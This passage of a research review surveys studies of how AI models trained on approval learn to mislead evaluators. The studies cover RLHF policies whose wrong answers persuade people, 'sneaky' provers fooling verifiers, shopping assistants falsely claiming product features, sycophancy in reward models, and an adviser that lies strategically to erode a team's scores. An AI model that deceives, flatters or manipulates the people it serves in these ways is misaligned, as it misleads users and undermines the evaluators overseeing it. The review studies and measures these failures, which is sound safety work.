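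### What the human results still show

Evaluators with an incentive to be right accepted wrong answers far more often after RLHF, and nothing in the critique contradicts this. But the critique does raise doubts about how often ordinary RLHF would produce models like these. The programming result is the stronger evidence on that question, because most of the problem descriptions were complete and the reward depended on real tests. It is also the result for which the predictor's accuracy is known.

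The question task still shows how little information a predictor can need. The reward models lacked the passages, so they could not have learned which answers were correct, only what a good argument sounds like. Optimizing against these models was enough to mislead people who had the passage and three minutes to search it.

This does less harm when the policy can also earn reward by being right, because a policy that can find the correct answer gives fewer wrong ones. The figures below combine the acceptance rates that Wen and colleagues measured for the general reward model with the accuracy figures from both studies. The last row assumes, as a worst case, that the corrected policy's wrong answers became as persuasive as the original policy's.

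| Policy | Wrong answers per 100 | Share of them accepted | Wrong and accepted, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 48 | 46.7% | 22 |
| Original RLHF | 50 | 70.2% | 35 |
| Corrected RLHF, worst case | 28 | 70.2% | 20 |

In the worst case, the false positive rate would be as high as in the original study, and wrong answers would be much harder to catch than before training. Evaluators would still approve slightly fewer wrong answers in total than before training, because there would be fewer to approve. Nobody has measured the real rate for a corrected policy, but it may well be lower, because a reward model given the full passage can penalise invented quotations.

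Nobody appears to have repeated the human part of Wen and colleagues' study with newer models. Current models are far more capable than the 7-billion-parameter ones used there, and would answer most QuALITY questions correctly. A fair repeat would need problems hard enough that evaluators would still see many wrong answers.

### Tricks learned against a small verifier

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained models to produce wrong solutions on purpose. They wanted to make correct solutions easier to check, and used the wrong ones to train the checker. A large model, the prover, solved grade-school maths problems, and a much smaller model, the verifier, learned from an answer key to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Half of the time, the researchers told the prover to be helpful and rewarded it for correct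 solutions that convinced the verifier. The other half, they told it to be sneaky and rewarded it for wrong solutions that convinced the verifier.

In each of several training rounds, the researchers first trained a new verifier on a mixture that included solutions from earlier provers, which exposed it to their tricks. They then trained the prover against that verifier. In the main runs, the verifier's initial training had used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's.

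Human contractors then had 45 seconds to judge each solution. Sneaky solutions from the early rounds often contained several obvious mistakes, and contractors caught a relatively large share of these solutions. In later rounds the flaws became smaller and more isolated, such as a single sentence wrongly translated into an equation, and the contractors' accuracy fell. GPT-4's ratings of short portions of each solution showed a similar change, with the worst portion still rated poorly but the average rating rising.

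The verifier was trained on which solutions were correct, without any human verdicts. The prover's training used only what fooled the verifier, yet the wrong solutions that were hardest for later verifiers to catch were also harder for people to catch. At least on simple maths, then, an AI can become better at misleading people by training against a weak model that makes some of the same mistakes they do.

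As the verifiers got better at predicting people over the rounds, the policy had fewer tricks left, but the remaining ones were more dangerous. The early verifiers were easy to fool with solutions that people could see through, which means they mispredicted people's judgments. Later verifiers rejected these crude tricks, and more of what still fooled them fooled people too. Better verifiers were also harder to exploit. Kirchner and colleagues trained separate attackers against verifiers of several sizes, and when the verifier had about a hundredth of the prover's computing power, none of the attackers found a successful trick after the first round within 8,000 training steps.

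Kirchner and colleagues describe their human experiment as a pilot study with design flaws, so it is weak evidence for the size of the change and better evidence for its direction. The sneaky prover's reward also used the answer key to make sure that its solutions were wrong, an advantage that a policy in ordinary RLHF lacks.

One of the attacks dropped that advantage and rewarded only the verifier's score. Against verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's computing power, it still kept the share of correct solutions below 20% until the fourth round. The same kind of model could learn to solve most of these problems when rewarded for correctness. A model that could learn to answer correctly can therefore still exploit its evaluator if the predictor scores something else higher. However, the attack fooled the verifier, and people might have rejected many of its solutions.

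A further experiment shows that evaluators can become less accurate even without any predictor of approval. When the researchers trained the prover only to get the correct answer, its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and contractors judged them less accurately and more slowly. More evaluator errors therefore don't prove exploitation by themselves. In the study by Wen and colleagues, the control run trained on correctness helps separate exploitation from other causes of error, because its wrong answers did not become nearly as convincing.

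### When the honest answer disappoints

The evaluators in these studies could have found the mistakes with more time. But a customer who asks a shopping assistant about a product often cannot check the reply until the product arrives, much like the evaluator in the analysis by Lang and colleagues who saw only a log. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this situation in *RLHS*, using a simulated shop. For each request, the assistant could choose among three products, each with a price and eight features such as screen resolution. The assistant could see a list of the features, which sometimes left one unspecified, but the customer had to ask about them.

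The training feedback came from a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, that played the customer and compared pairs of conversations. One assistant trained on feedback that the simulated customer gave immediately after the conversation. Another trained on hindsight feedback, which the simulated customer gave after learning more about how the purchase had turned out. With immediate feedback, the simulated customer's satisfaction rose during training while the real value of its purchases fell. In one example, the customer wanted 8K resolution, and the assistant claimed that two of the three products had it when none did.

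Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to use assistants trained in these two ways, both built on Llama 3 8B. Each participant needed a product that met a certain requirement. They chose questions from a short menu, read the assistant's replies and decided whether to buy. They rated the service from 1 to 5, learned whether the product met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could then keep the product or return it. The regret rate is how often they regretted their decision.

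| Result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The real value is −1 for a product that does not meet the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the maximum is 1.

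The first ratings were almost the same, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the honest assistant. Participants' first ratings correlated significantly with the real value of the decision for the assistant trained on hindsight, but not for the one trained on immediate feedback. The experiment shows that false claims can earn about as much immediate approval from people as good advice does, even when the training feedback came entirely from a simulated customer. It does not show how much approval the misleading assistant gained through training, because none of the participants used the original model.

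*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), by many of the same researchers, compared an AI assistant's claims before and after training on immediate satisfaction. The study used 1,200 shopping scenarios, each in three versions. In one the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, in another it lacked the feature, and in the third the assistant had no information about the feature. A language model then classified the assistant's claims.

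| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed the feature after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

These claims increased most when the assistant had no information, but they also became common when it had been given the correct answer. The researchers estimated the model's beliefs separately, using the probabilities it assigned to the options in a multiple-choice question. These beliefs changed less than the claims did, so the model seems to have become less likely to report what it believed, rather than worse at judging the products.

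To behave like this, an assistant needs to predict only that customers like to hear that the cheapest product has what they want. It doesn't have to distinguish one customer from another or predict anyone's exact rating. The policy had access to the correct answer in both the shopping experiment and the corrected QuALITY run, but the two rewarded that answer differently. In the QuALITY run, the reward model had the full passage and could score the correct choice higher, and accuracy rose. In the shop, the correct answer was sometimes that no product met the customer's requirement, and a satisfied customer with a false belief gave a better rating than a disappointed one with a true belief.

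## Preference data: what evaluators reward and how flattery follows

Recorded comparisons between chatbot responses show what evaluators prefer and how strongly. Researchers label each pair of responses with simple features, such as which one is more polite, and fit a regression that predicts the evaluator's choice from the labels. A feature with a large weight is something evaluators reward, or something that tends to accompany what they reward.

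### Twenty-four questions about each pair

Much of the later work on flattery in preference data builds on *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023). They used 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which crowdworkers for Anthropic picked the more helpful response in each pair. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 24 features (23 in the main text). Some features are merits, such as being truthful, relevant or logically sound. Others concern style, such as being concise, funny, structured or authoritative. Two features, agreement with the user's stated views and agreement with the user's implied views, concern flattery more directly.

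Each label φ is +1 if response A has more of the feature, −1 if B does, and 0 if they are similar. The regression finds a weight α for each feature, so that

P(evaluator picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … )))

This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with a weighted sum of labels in place of the difference between two learned scores.

No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. A response that is ahead on one of the strongest features and level on the rest is therefore preferred about 56% of the time. Matching the user's views remained among the most predictive features when the researchers left out a sixth of the data or one of the other features, though authoritativeness predicted choices better in some of these analyses. Truthfulness also raised a response's chance of being preferred.

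On 1,000 pairs held out from fitting, the regression matched the crowdworker's choice 71.3% of the time. A 52-billion-parameter preference model (Anthropic's name for a reward model) trained on the same data had reached about 72%. The standard error is about 1.4 points, so there is no clear difference between the two. Sharma and colleagues also tuned one setting of the regression on held-out data, which may have inflated its accuracy slightly.

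### Why so few features are enough

Evaluators' choices can be fairly predictable even though no single quality decides them, because small weights add up. A response that is ahead on four features, each worth 6 percentage points alone, wins about 72% of the time.

Evaluators turned out to weigh qualities such as truthfulness and relevance against each other in a simple way. The result does not show that a simple program could predict approval this well, because GPT-4 did the difficult part of judging which response was more truthful or more relevant. The simple weighting still helps a policy, since a language model can already write more assertively or agreeably and only has to learn that evaluators reward it.

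The two predictors may also have scored similarly because both were near the agreement ceiling. On some of the tasks described earlier, two people agreed no more than about 71% of the time. If the same is true of HH-RLHF, most of what the large model failed to predict was noise or personal taste, and extra parameters could not have helped much.

A weighted sum also lets one quality make up for the lack of another. Suppose that truthfulness, agreement with the user and assertiveness each have a weight of 0.2, within the range Sharma and colleagues found. A false response that agrees with the user and sounds more assertive then beats a true one about 55% of the time. Evaluators in this example value truth, but agreement and assertiveness together outweigh it and are easier to supply. The regression's 71.3% accuracy does not show how often such responses win in practice, because much of that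 accuracy may come from features that are real merits.

### Flattery against correction

Sharma and colleagues also directly tested the choice between a flattering answer and a true one. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space, and sorted them into eight difficulty levels by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true. In each prompt, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. The sycophantic response agreed with the user and was the one a preference model rated highest out of 4,096 attempts, so it was about as convincing as the researchers could make it.

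The preference model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic response higher than a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. That figure probably overstates how much the model favors flattery, because the model may have been rewarding detail, which the corrections lacked. When the truthful response explained why the user was wrong, the model usually scored it higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic response higher 45% of the time.

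Crowdworkers without internet access compared the same sycophantic responses with the explained corrections, and five people judged each pair. They tended to prefer the truth, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These workers were not the users who held the false beliefs, so the responses did not flatter them. They erred by failing to recognise a convincing falsehood, and a person who held the belief might do worse.

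The researchers then used the preference model to select among 4,096 responses from a model they had told to be sycophantic. Selection made the responses more truthful overall. On the hardest misconceptions, however, the selected response was still sycophantic about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for a selector that always preferred truthful responses. A truthful response was therefore available for about three quarters of these misconceptions, but the preference model chose a truthful response in only about a third of those cases.

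Results on more ordinary prompts were mixed. Choosing the best of up to 32 responses with the Claude 2 preference model reduced how often responses changed an answer to fit the user's suggestion or repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model more often repeated users' mistakes and gave kinder feedback on work that the user claimed to like. The same preference model chose less sycophantic responses when the researchers added a request for truthfulness before the conversation. It could evidently distinguish truthful responses from sycophantic ones to some extent, but it gave truth too little weight by default.

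These mixed results fit the condition that Shapira and colleagues later derived, under which more optimization does not always bring more flattery. The effect depends on which responses to a given prompt score highest.

### When agreement is deserved

A user who states a true belief deserves agreement, so a preference for agreeable responses isn't necessarily a mistake. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta tried to separate deserved from undeserved agreement. They had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid and rate each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The model's judgments matched human labels on about 92% of 398 test examples.

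They applied this grader to HH-RLHF, to votes from Chatbot Arena, and to Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by annotators in five countries.

| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the preference for agreeable responses as weak. A rule that picked the more agreeable response and guessed on ties would match evaluators only 55% of the time in HH-RLHF, 54% in Chatbot Arena and 51% in Community Alignment. But when one response was more agreeable than the other, evaluators chose it about 59% of the time in the first two datasets. This is no smaller than the effect Sharma and colleagues found, although they held other features constant and Bhattacharjee and colleagues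 did not. The two groups disagree more about whether the preference is a mistake than about its size.

To see when evaluators reward agreement, the researchers divided the data by the kind of claim the user made. For each kind, the next table gives the share of pairs where the preferred response was more agreeable, minus the share where it was less agreeable.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
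|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

In HH-RLHF, evaluators mostly rewarded agreement that was deserved or at least defensible. Chatbot Arena is more worrying because its users rewarded agreement with invalid moral or interpersonal claims even more than agreement with valid factual ones. They also rewarded agreement more when the stakes were high, whereas HH-RLHF crowdworkers rewarded it less. Part of the difference may be that Chatbot Arena voters judge answers to their own questions, while the crowdworkers only had to imagine that they had written the request. But the datasets also contain different conversations and responses, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the evaluator's role.

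If most users' claims are valid, agreeing with them is usually right, but a reward model may learn from this to favor agreement even when a claim is false. New human ratings would correct this only where evaluators object to the agreement, and many Chatbot Arena users did not.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Evaluators are in an especially weak position to judge advice about their personal conflicts, because they hear only their own side of the story. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first measured how often 11 AI models took the user's side. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Every poster had been judged to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

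Two preregistered experiments then tested how people react. In one, 804 participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read an AI response that either defended or criticised their behaviour. In the other, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers instructed the model to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified. They used a November 2024 version, which predates the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew for excessive flattery.

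| Effect of the AI taking the participant's side | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the response | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the AI's morals | +6% | +9% |
| Willingness to use it again | +13% | +13% |
| Belief in having been right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −28% | −10% |

In the live conversations, people rated the flattering version's quality 0.46 points higher than the critical version's on a seven-point scale. The published confidence interval implies that ratings varied between people with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of the flattering version would be higher than one of the critical version about 59% of the time. Evaluators' preference for flattery is therefore modest here too, though optimization could still exploit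 it.

A policy would not need to know much about a person to benefit from flattering them. None of the traits that Cheng and colleagues measured, including personality, demographics and attitudes to AI, significantly changed the effects. Participants also did not seem to notice the flattery, since they described the flattering and critical versions as objective or fair about equally often. Most users seem susceptible to flattery, whereas the weaknesses in the experiments by Williams and colleagues were rare.

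The design's main weakness is that it compared flattery with a critical version of GPT-4o that treated the participant's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", which is harsher than an honest adviser would usually be. A balanced response might have earned as much approval as a flattering one. The researchers had also deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, so the flattering version may have been closer to the truth in some of them. The imagined disputes are somewhat better on this point, because the forum's verdict gives an outside reason to think the participant was in the wrong.

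In the version of their study published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. They also found that the 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

### Length, confidence and formatting

Evaluators also reward features unrelated to the user's opinions. Length predicted votes well in *RSI Arena*, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that longer responses are overrepresented among the preferred ones in preference datasets generally. It lists several other biases that researchers have found in reward models, including higher scores for overconfidence, redundant blank space and invented supporting details. The invented details resemble the made-up evidence in the study by Wen and colleagues.

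*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such biases survive in five good reward models, including the leader on a standard benchmark. Three of the five came from the Skywork series by Liu and colleagues. The researchers changed one feature of a response at a time while keeping its answer the same. This is stronger evidence than a regression, because nothing else important should differ between the two versions.

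To test the effect of length, they took correct solutions to school maths problems and had a language model expand them from about 170 words to about 480. The oldest reward model could not tell right solutions from wrong ones at ordinary length, yet it often preferred the expanded correct solutions to shorter wrong ones. Several newer models had the opposite bias, sometimes preferring a short wrong solution to a long correct one. Their developers had selected the training data to remove the preference for length and seem to have overcorrected. People may not share this new bias. If they don't, a policy that learned it would be responding to the reward model's mistake rather than to one its evaluators make.

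The results for confidence were more uniform. When the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of a correct answer, the reward models' accuracy in scoring it above a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. All five also scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. Training a policy on any of them would therefore reward it for sounding certain, whether or not it was.

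Fein and colleagues then added a user's suggestion to questions that each reward model had judged correctly without one. When the suggestion was wrong, the reward models agreed with it 24% to 63% of the time. The best general predictors were not always the least sycophantic. One of the newer models agreed with nearly every correct suggestion but with 58% of the incorrect ones too.

Some of these biases are easy to reduce. For length, the researchers averaged the reward model's internal activations on long and short versions of the same answers, took the difference as a direction, and removed the component of each activation along that direction. This reduced the bias, while average accuracy on the benchmark fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The same approach worked for hedging. Because reducing the length bias barely changed accuracy, an ordinary accuracy test can hardly distinguish a reward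 model with such a bias from one without it.

The approach failed for agreement with the user, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones or did other damage. This would be expected if evaluators reward agreement partly because users are often right. Fein and colleagues add that preference data mixes real quality with several superficial features, so correcting one bias can shift the reward to another superficial feature.

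### From recorded choices to trained behaviour

A feature can predict approval without training having exploited it. Evaluators may have preferred agreeable responses in HH-RLHF because those responses were also better in some way that none of the 24 questions captured. Even if evaluators do reward agreement itself, a policy might get more reward by becoming more informative, or might already have been agreeable before training on approval. To show that a preference caused a behaviour, researchers would have to train copies of one model on rewards that differ only in that preference and compare the results. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on the preference datasets they examined, and Fein and colleagues did not test what policies learn from the biased reward models.

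Flattery could also come from somewhere other than preference data. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 saved versions of open models, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The versions came from three stages of training: the base model, which has only learned to predict text; supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example conversations; and preference optimization. Each model answered multiple-choice questions, some of which came with a claim such as "I think the answer is B".

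The researchers wanted to separate how strongly a claim influences a model from how firmly the model held its answer. They measured the model's lead, which is the natural logarithm of the probability of its own answer divided by the probability of the answer the claim suggests, and the push, which is how much the claim reduces that lead. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. For example, a base model that gives its own answer 60% and the suggested one 20% has a lead of 1.1, so a push of 1.5 changes its answer. A later version that gives them 98% and 0.5% has a lead of 5.3, so it keeps its answer after a push of 3 and looks less sycophantic, even though the claim influenced it twice as much.

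By this measure, every base model already deferred to claims in the question and gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable stranger. Later training mostly preserved this ranking of sources and made the models harder to sway. A model can apparently learn to treat people's claims as evidence just by imitating human text, so this kind of deference cannot have started with training on approval.

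The tendency to give in when a user disagreed had a different origin. When a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept a correct answer, but every later version abandoned it more often than its base model did. When the user instead suggested a specific wrong answer, later versions switched to it on 61–100% of the questions they had answered correctly. Several switched almost as often when they had been nearly certain of their original answer.

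This habit was present after supervised fine-tuning, before the models had trained on any preferences. With preference optimization, it became stronger in the OLMo-2 family of models and weaker in the Tülu 3 family. The example conversations used for fine-tuning may reflect what people approve of, for instance if earlier chatbots wrote some of them, but Yao and colleagues did not investigate which part of the data was responsible. Their test allowed no reasoning and only one follow-up message, so larger models that think before answering may behave differently. Sharma and colleagues also found in 2023 that Claude 2 was already sycophantic at the start of reinforcement learning.

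Bhattacharjee and colleagues came closest to the controlled comparison, although they used an AI judge instead of human evaluators. They chose 20 values that seemed likely to make a judge favour flattery, such as supportiveness, and had another language model write two grading guides for each, one prioritising the value and the other its opposite. Under the guide for social harmony, the judge had to reward responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B against each guide.

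After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to show these values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for models trained on the opposite values and 37.9% for models trained with a neutral judge. The gap was positive for all 20 values and was still growing. So a reward that favours agreement can cause flattery, but in this experiment it caused little, even though the researchers had picked the values to produce it. When they picked 20 values at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

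Telling a model about the user had a larger effect than any of this training. The same researchers gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of an invented user, followed by a message written to tempt the model into agreeing with that user. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by between 0.3 percentage points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 (GPT-4o Mini), with an average of 7. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the models were responding to the details about this user. The profile may have caused part of the increase by making the user's claims more believable, since the researchers had written each message to fit its persona.

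## Experiments that steer people using an explicit model of them

To find out how much influence depends on accurate prediction, researchers would ideally build several models of the same people, use each one to steer them, and compare the effects. The closest studies come from psychology, computer vision and political science. In most of them, researchers train a model to respond as people do, use a program to find whatever pushes the model towards a chosen response, and then try the result on real people. A perfect model would respond exactly as people do, so the difference between the simulated effect and the real one shows roughly how much the model's errors reduce the effect.

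The participants chose between squares, invested small sums, decided whose answers to trust or named the object in a picture. They were not evaluators in the usual sense, and nobody trained an AI on their verdicts. The experiments measure how accurate a model must be to change what people do, and winning undeserved approval is only one possible use of such a model.

### Three simple tasks

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, recorded how people behaved under ordinary conditions and used the records to train a recurrent neural network, which predicted each person's next action from a memory it updated at every step. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second program, the adversary, which controlled some feature of the task. The adversary was trained only against the network before being tested on new people recruited online.

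In the squares task, people repeatedly chose between two squares, and some choices earned a cent. The adversary tried to make them prefer one particular square. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it controlled only their timing. The task and the training data, from 484 people, came from Dan and Loewenstein (2019). Their paper, *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, launched a competition to test whether quantitative models influence choices more effectively than general psychological principles.

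In the key-press task, people pressed the space bar when a common shape appeared and held back when a rare one did. The adversary could change the order of the shapes but not the number of each.

In each of the investment game's ten rounds, the participant received 20 units of money and could entrust some of it to a partner, played by the adversary. The entrusted amount tripled, and the adversary decided how much to return. One version of the adversary tried to earn as much as possible, while another tried to leave both players with equal totals.

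| Task | People tested | Without the adversary | With the adversary | Predicted in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares: choices of the target | 157 | 50% expected | 70% | 76.4% |
| Key presses: errors in 350 trials | 139 | 9.5 | 11.7 | No figure given |
| Investment game | 364 | Random repayments | Both versions moved results significantly towards their goals | Slightly larger effects |

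In the squares task, the adversary shifted people's choices by 20 percentage points, about three quarters of the 26.4 points predicted by the simulation. Some of the shortfall may have arisen regardless of the model's quality, because the people tested came from a different pool than the people in the training data. But the researchers had also compared 162 versions of the adversary and kept the one that did best against the network. This kind of selection favours versions that exploit quirks of the network that people don't share.

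A second test in the same study shows that the loss can be small when the model is very good. Dezfouli and colleagues replaced the people with 1,000 simulated learners that used Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error learning algorithm. They fitted a network to the learners' choices and trained an adversary against it. The learners chose the target 73.4% of the time, while the simulation had predicted 73.8%.

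Even that network could not have predicted individual choices with certainty, because Q-learners choose partly at random. For much of the task, the adversary kept their probability of choosing the target at about 70–80%, so someone who knew the algorithm exactly would have guessed wrong on a fifth or more of those choices. Steering requires knowing how an action changes the probabilities, which is possible even when individual choices are unpredictable.

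The study also includes a test of an adversary trained on a poor model of people, Q-learners. Against the network fitted to people, this adversary achieved a target share of 58.1%, compared with 76.4% for the adversary trained on that network. Training on the wrong model therefore preserved about 31% of the simulated effect. Dezfouli and colleagues did not try the Q-learner adversary on real people. If people had fallen short of the simulation by the same proportion as before, they would have chosen the target about 56% of the time, a small effect.

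These results show that a better model steers people further. But the paper doesn't report how often each model correctly predicted a person's next choice, so we can't place the results on a scale from chance to the agreement ceiling.

### How little the models contained

The networks were tiny, with ten units for the squares task, eight for the key-press task and three for the investment game. According to their supplement, Dezfouli and colleagues chose these sizes by cross-validation, which tests a model on data held out from fitting. Centaur, the version of Llama fine-tuned to predict human behaviour, is far larger.

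In the key-press task, the adversary also received no information about the person it faced. It derived a single order for the shapes from the behaviour of people in general and used it on everyone. Errors still rose by 23%. The researchers call this increase modest, but the adversary had almost nothing to exploit except people's general tendency to make more mistakes later in the task.

The investment game is the closest of the three to an evaluator's situation, because people had to decide how far to trust a partner based on the results they had seen. Both versions of the adversary used the same three-unit network to model people. The version that aimed for equality produced a smaller gap between the players' earnings than random repayments did. As in the simulations by Lang and colleagues, a model of people can be used for or against their interests, depending on what the system optimizes.

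All these networks learned from people's behaviour in ordinary conditions, so they can make errors in the unusual conditions an adversary creates. Dezfouli and colleagues kept the networks small partly to limit these errors. They also suggest refitting the network whenever people fail to behave as predicted, and they expect this process to converge in many cases. Developers already do something similar when they collect fresh human comparisons during RLHF, so the loss of a quarter in the squares task is not inherent to modelling people.

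George, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Attractor Inversion*, later modelled behaviour in the squares and key-press tasks with networks of only four hidden units, the size that cross-validation selected every time. They looked for the preference each network settles into if the same kind of event keeps happening. In the squares task, when choices kept going unrewarded, the preference for one option moved from log-odds of −0.24 (44%) to 1.11 (75%) under an adversary. The adversary seems to have changed how people responded in general, not just a series of separate choices.

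They also report that the network fitted to a person's ordinary behaviour predicted how susceptible that person would be, with a correlation of −0.60. Just over a third of the participants resisted the adversary, and these people had been nearly indifferent between the options beforehand. But if susceptibility means the change from a person's starting point, random error in measuring that starting point would produce a negative correlation by itself. To test the finding, researchers would therefore need to predict who is susceptible before anyone meets an adversary.

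### An AI adviser with two models of trust

*Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) used a task closer to judging an AI's answers than the squares that paid a cent. Teams of three students played a trivia game with an AI adviser. The players answered each question alone, saw the AI's answer, and discussed what to do. Each player then divided points among the three students and the AI according to how much they trusted each answer. The team scored the points given to whoever was right, and learned the correct answer before the next question.

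For the first ten of 25 questions, the AI was right 75% of the time. That earned it a good deal of trust, since the students answered 63% of the easy questions and 35% of the hard ones correctly over the whole game. For each of the remaining 15 questions, the AI chose whether to give a right or a wrong answer, aiming to harm the team. A wrong answer could lose the team points immediately, but it could also reduce the trust the AI needed to do harm later. To weigh these effects, the AI needed to predict how trust would change.

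Twelve teams faced an AI that used a model from psychology, in which a player's trust in a teammate depends on how many right and wrong answers that teammate has given. The other 13 faced an AI that used a small neural network.

| | Psychological model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to | The team's own first ten rounds | An initial set of teams |
| Memory | All earlier rounds | Last five rounds |
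| Planning | To the end of the game | Five rounds ahead |
| Goal | Widen the gap between the team's expected scores without and with the AI | Lower the team's expected score |
| Harm to the team | p = 0.12 | p < 0.01 |

The neural network predicted teams outside its training data better than the psychological model did. The psychological model was worse than a rule that gave everyone equal weight at predicting how players divided their trust, but slightly better at predicting teams' total scores. Average scores fell under both attacks, but only the fall with the neural network was statistically significant. The difference between the two attacks was also significant (p < 0.05).

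This is the only one of these experiments in which two models of different accuracy guided the same kind of attack on real people, and the more accurate one did more harm. The psychological model may still have been accurate enough to be dangerous, because a p-value of 0.12 with 12 teams is weak evidence that there was no harm, and that model did have some information about the teams' scores. The abstract of the 2026 version by Musaffar and colleagues also describes a smaller gap between the two models, saying that the psychological one does "not lag too far behind" in predicting how people appraise their teammates.

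The small sample also makes the size of the difference uncertain. If each team counts as one observation, an ordinary t-test on groups of 12 and 13 reaches p = 0.05 only when their averages differ by at least about 0.83 standard deviations. A study of this size can therefore detect only large differences, and it is likely to overestimate the ones it detects.

A bigger problem is that the two attacks differed in their goals and planning as well as their models. The researchers added a term to the psychological version's goal to compensate for its model's performance. That version also planned to the end of the game, while the neural network version planned only five rounds ahead, a difference that should, if anything, have helped the psychological version. A cleaner experiment would keep the goal and the planning the same and change only the model.

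No team faced an AI that gave wrong answers without using a model of trust, either. Any adviser that is wrong more often will hurt a team that continues to trust it, so the comparison with the first ten rounds doesn't show how much of the harm came from prediction. The same problem applies to a further test, in which Musaffar and colleagues replayed the games to four language models and had them divide the points. All four scored significantly lower during the attacks, even though the AI had planned those attacks using models of human trust. Their scores may have dropped because the wrong answers were well timed, or just because there were more of them.

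The teams noticed that something was wrong and gave fewer and fewer points to the AI's answers during the attack guided by the neural network, but too late to prevent the harm. They had unusually good feedback, since they saw the correct answer after every question. The neural network, by contrast, used only the round number and who had been right or wrong, not the subject of the question or the players' conversation or personalities.

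### Pictures that mislead networks and people

An adversarial image is a picture with small changes that cause a vision network to misclassify it. The same changes often fool other networks, including ones the attacker can't access. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar et al., 2018) tested whether these changes also fool people.

The researchers used ten networks to create patterns that they added to pictures, and showed each altered picture to 38 people for about a fifteenth of a second. Participants had to choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". As a control, the researchers added the same patterns upside down, which would degrade a picture about as much without pushing it towards the wrong label.

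People were less accurate on the adversarial images than on the controls, clearly so for pets and vegetables (p < 0.001) and borderline for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05). Many people were tested on more than one group. Counting each person once per group, accuracy was lower on the adversarial images in 61 of 91 cases. In another condition, neither label was correct. People might have to choose between "cat" and "dog" for an aeroplane with changes designed to make it look like a dog. In all three groups, they chose the targeted label significantly more than half the time, so the changes influenced which mistake they made.

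The effect on people was still modest, whereas the same attacks succeeded 57–89% of the time against two networks not used to make the images. People with unlimited viewing time generally saw the right object. Even with the short exposure, the bias towards the targeted label was significant only when people answered relatively quickly.

Elsayed and colleagues had also tried to make the networks process images more like people do, by adding a layer that blurs a picture towards its edges as the human eye does. In an informal check on one picture of a cat, the altered version looked less like a dog when they removed this layer or used fewer networks. Yet networks trained with the layer were slightly worse at classifying ordinary photographs. One scored 75.2% with it and 80.2% without it. The check on one picture is very weak evidence, but it suggests that a network can become more useful for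 misleading people while becoming less accurate on an ordinary test.

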